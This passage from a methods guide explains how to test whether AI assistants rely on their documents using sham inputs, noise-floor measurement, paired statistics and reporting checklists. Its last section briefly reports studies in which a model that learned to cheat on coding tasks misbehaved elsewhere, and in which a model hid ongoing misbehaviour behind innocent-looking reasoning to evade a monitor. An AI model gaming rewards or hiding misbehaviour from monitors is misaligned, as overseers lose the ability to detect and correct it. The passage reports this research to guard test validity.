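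The task was also a poor test of memory because the robot saw the coloured cube again at the start of the second attempt, so it didn't need its old records. It still succeeded only 34.0% of the time with three colours and 23.5% with five, barely better than guessing.

The researchers therefore built ChainBench, which requires memory. An early episode shows which of two drawers holds an object, and the robot later has to choose between closed drawers that look identical. The table gives results for 202 cases.

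| Memory | Correct drawer chosen | Task completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.0% | 39.1% |
| Shuffled records | 51.5% | 38.6% |
| Real records | 100% | 74.3% |
| Correct drawer given directly | 100% | 74.3% |

Shuffled records were no better than no memory, as expected if the choice depends on the facts. The last row shows that the remaining failures came from the robot's movements, not its memory. The researchers selected the records and a fixed program read them, so the result confirms that the test can detect memory use but doesn't show how well a robot would manage its own memory.

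### Notes that outlive their source

An agent may read a document once, write notes and later answer from the notes. If a tester replaces the document with a sham after the agent has written its notes, the answer may stay the same even though it came from the document.

Chu (2026) measured this with hospital records in *When Evidence Changes*. In each of 13 patients' records, Chu replaced one medication order with a version at twice the strength, then had two small models list the patient's medicines.

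| What the model worked from | Qwen2.5-7B gave the new strength | Mistral-7B gave the new strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The current documents | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Notes rebuilt from scratch | 8 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Notes repaired where the source had changed | 9 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
| Old notes | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

With the old notes, each model gave the old strength for eight patients. The surrounding software decided when to update the notes, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would notice a change by itself.

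Updating the notes didn't guarantee a correct answer. In all 18 failures with rebuilt or repaired notes, the medicine's new strength was in the prompt but missing from the answer. In 16 of them, the model had already left out that medicine before the change, so these failures look more like incomplete lists than reliance on the old strength.

Re-reading also left out some medicines. It produced a list with the new strength and all the other medicines in 9 and 10 patients' cases, compared with 8 and 7 for repaired notes. In a later test on 19 other patients, re-reading again picked up every new strength, but none of Chu's four main comparisons was statistically significant.

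A sham test of an agent with memory should therefore start before the agent takes notes, or clear its notes before it reads the sham input.

### When the scrambled source works just as well

A system may score the same with the real and scrambled sources because it doesn't use the facts in them, because it already has those facts from elsewhere, or because the task doesn't require them. The no-evidence arm, which runs the same system with an empty graph or memory, helps separate these explanations.

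| Score with no source | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| About the same, and well above guessing | The system knows the facts, or the task doesn't need them |
| About the same, and close to guessing | The system isn't using the facts, or they never reached it |
| Clearly lower | Having a source helps, but these particular facts don't |

A score close to guessing can also mean that the system can't do the task at all, as the robot's results with coloured cubes suggest. Researchers can check for this by giving the system the answer directly, as in ChainBench.

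When the system scores high without a source, the tester can rerun that arm with invented names in the questions. If the score drops sharply, the system was answering the original questions from memory. If it stays high, the questions reveal their own answers. For example, a question about when a pool closes might include the fact that it closes two hours after the library, which shuts at 4 p.m.

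## Analysing the results and reporting them

An assistant can answer the same question differently even when it reads the same page both times. A tester has to know how often this happens before treating a changed answer as an effect of the sham.

### Measuring the noise floor

Hosted models can give different answers to the same input even at temperature 0. A company's servers process several users' requests together, and the number in each batch depends on demand. The batch size affects how the computer rounds its calculations, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (quoted in Willison, 2025) identifies this changing load as the main reason that outputs vary. People who run their own models can avoid the problem, but doing so can slow the models down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference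 in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode that is about 34% slower on average.

How much answers vary between runs depends on the task. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models ten times at temperature 0 on 150 short tasks that required correct tool calls. The models' answers changed between right and wrong on only 0.7% to 2.7% of tasks. Results on longer tasks often vary more. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 programming tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail when the same model attempted them twice at temperature 0. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) reports changes in 12.1% to 14.3% of web-browsing tasks. But in *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer tasks five times each and got identical scores on 48 of them.

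With live search, the retrieved pages can vary as well. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) asked assistants to recommend products and repeated each request 30 times within a day. Of the brands recommended in at least one of two runs of the same request, 50% to 61% appeared in both. The researchers work for a company in this market.

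Variation between runs can also move the average score. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran programming agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't eliminate the variation, and it lowered one agent's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour being tested. Keeping the normal settings and averaging several runs is better.

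### Subtracting the noise floor

*Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning and Li, 2026) separates the effect of changing the documents from ordinary variation between runs. A system answered 400 questions twice using one part of a web collection and twice using all seven parts. Answers based on different collections disagreed in meaning in 21.1% of comparisons, but answers based on the same collection also disagreed in 10.9%, so the change of collection accounts for only about 10.25 points. When Ning and Li required identical wording, the figures were 81.2% and 74.8%, so almost all the apparent change was ordinary variation.

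The same calculation works for a sham test with at least two runs per arm:

Excess change = disagreement between real and sham answers − average disagreement between reruns within each arm

The excess change is not the percentage of questions affected. If a sham lowers the chance of answering "6 p.m." from 90% to 60%, and all other answers are "5 p.m.", the excess change is only 9 points.

Accuracy alone can miss changes like these. In Ning and Li's test, accuracy fell by only 1.5 points because gains cancelled out most of the losses. On 40 questions, the two runs with each collection produced the same answer, but that answer differed between collections. For 35 of those questions, neither answer matched the reference, so the change had no effect on accuracy.

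A plain rerun can also understate the noise floor, because it leaves out the effect of editing, which the harmless paraphrase arm measures. Chen and colleagues report 11 to 58 times as much variation between harmless rewordings of their tasks as between reruns. However, that ratio compares variation on individual tasks with variation in average scores. When both are counted the same way, the published figures imply that rewording changed roughly 1% to 3.4% of results and rerunning changed 0.1% to 1.2%. The two rates were about equal for one model.

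Rewording had a clearer effect on the shopping assistants. When Jack and colleagues used different words for the same request, such as "best CRM" and "top CRM", the overlap between recommendations fell to 29%.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses a similar control for images. An editing program either removed an object from a picture or reproduced the picture without removing anything. On the same 500 cases, removing the object moved the model's answers about 0.06 further than reproducing the picture did, on a scale from 0 to 1. The editing process alone therefore didn't explain the effect.

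### Comparing the arms question by question

Suppose the town's assistant answers 200 questions once with the real pages and once with matched shams:

| | Right with sham | Wrong with sham | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Right with real page** | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| **Wrong with real page** | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| **Total** | 110 | 90 | 200 |

The assistant scores 75% with the real pages and 55% with the shams. Because both arms use the same questions, the analysis can be paired:

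Difference = (50 − 10) / 200 = 20 points

Standard error = √[50 + 10 − (50 − 10)² / 200] / 200 = 3.6 points

Approximate 95% interval = 20 ± 1.96 × 3.6 = 13 to 27 points

Treating the arms as two separate sets of questions would give a wider interval, from 11 to 29 points. Pairing narrows the interval because some questions are easy or hard in both arms, and comparing each question with itself removes that variation.

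McNemar's test checks whether the 50–10 split could be due to chance. It excludes the 140 questions with the same result in both arms. If the sham made no difference, the other 60 should split roughly evenly.

McNemar's statistic = (|50 − 10| − 1)² / (50 + 10) = 25.4

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 in about 5% of tests, and a value as high as 25.4 in fewer than one in a million. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes free software that uses this formula for larger samples and an exact calculation when fewer than 25 questions changed.

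Random changes between runs go in both directions, so they don't bias the 20-point difference, and the interval already allows for them. They do inflate the count of 60 changed results. Suppose rerunning the real arm changes 16 results and rerunning the sham arm changes 32, an average of 24. Subtracting 24 from 60 leaves 36 more changes than reruns alone would produce. If the tester runs every question several times, the paired calculation should use each question's average score in each arm.

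### Related questions and repeated comparisons

These calculations assume the questions are independent. If one answer contains five claims, or ten questions use the same page, a single odd answer or page can affect several results. Treating those results as independent makes the interval too narrow. Miller found that accounting for shared passages made the standard error three times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage.

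Khan and Bhuyan drew whole questions at random from their data, allowing repeats, and kept each question's arms and claims (up to seven) together. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If several questions share a page, the tester should draw whole pages instead. *ChainCheck* (2026) shows how much this can matter. One of its comparisons had 122 records but only 52 groups with shared documents. Because some groups were much larger than others, the 52 provided only about as much information as 21 equal-sized groups.

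Comparing two assistants requires a difference-in-differences, which subtracts one assistant's drop from the other's. Suppose a second assistant scores 85% with real pages and 72% with shams. Its 13-point drop is 7 points smaller than the first assistant's. If each drop has a standard error of 3.6 points and the errors are unrelated, the interval for that difference runs from −17 to 3 points, so the two may depend on the documents equally. The second assistant's drop may also be smaller because it already knows more of the answers, so the comparison is fairer on questions that neither assistant can answer without documents.

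The more comparisons a tester makes, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64%. Holm's method corrects for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. An adjusted value can't be smaller than the one before it. For example, p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04 become 0.03, 0.06 and 0.06, so only the first remains significant.

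The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the tester made, including those left out of the report. Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models, which allow 36 pairwise comparisons. After Holm's correction for all 36, three of the eight differences in score between models ranked next to each other were not significant.

### Choosing the sample size

More questions and more runs both improve precision, but they reduce different kinds of noise. Miller gives a formula for the smallest difference that a test has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level. In simplified form, it is

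Smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √[(*Q* + 2*W* / *K*) / *n*]

*Q* is the variance of the real–sham difference across questions, *W* is the variance between runs of the same question, *K* is the number of runs per arm, and *n* is the number of questions. Extra runs reduce only the contribution of *W*. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

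Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that noise between runs usually exceeded noise from the choice of questions, so repeated runs are often worthwhile. In one example with 164 programming questions, a gap between two models had to reach 11 points to be significant. With paired analysis and averaging over runs, 2 to 4 points was enough.

In the pool assistant's test, which had only one run per arm, 30% of the results changed. With 200 questions, the test could reliably detect a difference of about 11 points. Detecting 5 points would take more than 900 questions. According to a power analysis summarised in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point gain for programming agents takes about nine runs, and a 1-point gain about 36.

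### When there is no significant difference

A result that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the test was too small. The tester should therefore choose the smallest effect of interest (5 points in the table) before the test and compare the whole interval with it.

| Real minus sham (95% interval) | Conclusion |
| --- | --- |
| 20 points (13 to 27) | The content has an effect large enough to matter |
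| 2.5 points (1 to 4) | There is an effect, but it is smaller than 5 points |
| 2 points (−6 to 10) | The test is inconclusive |
| 1 point (−2 to 4) | Any average effect is smaller than 5 points |

*Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) tested models that predict whether a scientific paper will be accepted. It compared removing evidence with making a sham edit in 93 papers. For one model, the difference was 0.000 standard deviations (−0.012 to 0.012). The paper notes that this doesn't prove the model is insensitive to evidence in general.

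For another model, the estimate was −0.028, with an interval of −0.059 to 0.002, which includes zero. Leaving out five faulty removals changed the estimate only slightly, to −0.033, but the interval became −0.065 to −0.002, so the result went from non-significant to significant.

Even a narrow interval around zero doesn't show that the model ignored its documents, since it may also have memorised the answers, or gains and losses may have cancelled out.

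The test itself could also be broken. A positive control checks this by including questions that the model can answer only from the document, such as questions about an invented pool. If the assistant gets 38 of 40 right with the real pages and 1 of 40 with the shams, the documents clearly reached the model and the scoring can detect dependence on them. If it gets 38 right in both arms, the shams probably leak the answers. If it gets almost none right in either arm, the documents may never have reached the model.

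A strong positive control doesn't prove that the test can detect weak dependence. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, addressed a similar problem by training models on medical advice and varying the harmful share to create changes of known size. A document tester could mix 20 invented-fact questions with 180 that the model can answer from memory. Based on the 38–1 result, the overall score should drop by about 9 points with shams, and the test should be able to detect that drop.

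Kaplan also found that a null result can depend on the model's settings. When one model reasoned step by step before answering, its answers hardly changed even if three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice grew. A null result from a sham test likewise applies only to the settings used.

### Reading the arms together

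In the table below, the first three columns show whether accuracy is high or low, and the fourth shows how often the model gives the foil after a counterfactual edit. In every row except the last, we assume that the differences are well above the noise floor and that the positive control worked.

| Real | Matched sham | No evidence | Foil after edit | What the pattern supports | Rival explanations |
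| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Low | Low | Often | The answers depend on the documents' content | The model may copy any value in the right place without understanding the text |
| High | High | High | Often | The model doesn't need the content but follows it when it changes | It may use the document only when the document conflicts with its memory |
| High | High | High | Rarely | The model doesn't need the content and resists this false version | It may have ignored the page, or read it and rejected the foil |
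| High | High | Low | Often or rarely | Something the sham shares with the real page is enough | The sham leaks the answer, another document repeats it, or the topic helps the model remember it |
| High | Low | High | Often or rarely | The sham lowers the score below what memory alone achieves | The sham distracts the model, or the instructions make it refuse |
| Low | Low | Low | Rarely | Nothing about whether the model uses documents | The task is too hard, the documents didn't arrive, or the scoring is faulty |

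Farmanfarmaian's mathematics test resembled the fifth row in one respect, since scores were lower with off-topic solutions than with none. *CUE-R* distinguishes removing a passage, which tests whether the model needs it, from replacing it, which tests whether the model can withstand a misleading substitute. If replacing a passage lowers the score, a removal arm helps show whether the substitute did harm.

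The average can also hide a mixture of patterns. If half the questions follow the first row and half the second, the average sham score will be intermediate, even though no single question follows an intermediate pattern. This is another reason to report known and unknown questions separately.

### Describing the sham

Readers can't judge these explanations without knowing what the sham contained. Medical researchers often leave this out. In *TIDieR-Placebo*, Howick, Webster and colleagues (2020) cite a review that found adequate descriptions of placebos in only 8.2% of drug trials and 26.7% of other trials. They suggest one reason is the mistaken belief that placebos are inert.

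In some trials of the flu drug oseltamivir, the placebo contained dehydrocholic acid, presumably to match the drug's bitter taste. The acid can cause stomach and bowel symptoms, so comparing the two groups may have understated how often the drug caused them.

Howick and colleagues surveyed specialists and developed a 13-item checklist that includes the placebo's purpose, materials, procedures and any later changes. Researchers who follow it describe the placebo alongside the active treatment and report any check of the blinding. The list below adapts the checklist for sham inputs. The last three items go further than the original because answers can be lost or misjudged in document tests in ways that don't occur in medical trials.

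| Item | What to report | Example from the pool test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact text | Each real and sham input side by side, with titles, search previews and instructions | Both versions of the pool page and the full prompt |
| Construction | What the sham leaves out and why, who or what wrote it, and any later changes | A person replaced the Sunday row with one for public holidays |
| Matching | Measured differences between each sham and its original | Lengths differ by a median of 2% and at most 9% |
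| Detection check | How often the model and an outside classifier identified the shams | The Bang index was 0.05 for shams and 0.02 for real pages, shown without the question |
| Exclusions | The number removed from each arm, the reasons and when the tester decided | 12 of 212 questions removed before the test because the sham leaked the answer |
| Abstentions | Refusals in each arm, separate from wrong answers | 4 refusals with real pages and 61 with shams |
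| Scoring | Accepted answers, grader, model version, settings, number of runs and noise floor | Fixed list of accepted times, with two runs per arm |

Exclusions and abstentions can change which questions a comparison covers. Khan and Bhuyan started with 500 questions from QAMPARI. The base model declined to answer 37% of them, and Search-R1 declined 52%. After they also removed answers in the wrong format, 241 of the base model's answers and 186 of Search-R1's remained. If the missing questions were the hardest to cite correctly, Search-R1's results would look too good. Khan and Bhuyan found no sign of this, but readers could not have considered the possibility without the published counts.

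### Training a model on the test

A sham test can lose its value if developers train a model to pass it. Khan and Bhuyan propose training with their planting probe, penalising a model whenever its citation moves to the passage with the planted words. This might teach the model to cite the source it used. But they always planted the words at the end of a passage, so a model could instead learn to ignore odd endings and still choose citations by word overlap in the rest of the passage.

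Other kinds of training have produced improvements that didn't carry over. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then behaved badly in other situations. Further safety training with chat-style prompts made its behaviour look good in chat tests, but the problems remained when it worked as an agent. Kaplan also describes an experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised a model whenever a monitor found misbehaviour in its written reasoning. The model learned to keep misbehaving while writing reasoning that looked innocent.

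Sham tests can have the same problem because every method of making shams can leave its own traces. *ChainCheck* warns that near-perfect scores on tests of whether evidence is sufficient can hide sensitivity to how the researchers built the examples. A model trained on many shams with a missing table row might learn to refuse whenever a row is missing, without checking whether the rest of the page answers the question.

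Publishing the exact text makes this more likely, since later models may train on it unintentionally. Testers can keep some shams private while they are in use, then publish them and write new ones. The new set should include different kinds of sham, such as a page that mentions the closing time only in a paragraph, or one with a missing row that has nothing to do with the question. If a model correctly reports the missing time on 95% of the old shams but only 40% of the new ones, it has probably learned the old format.
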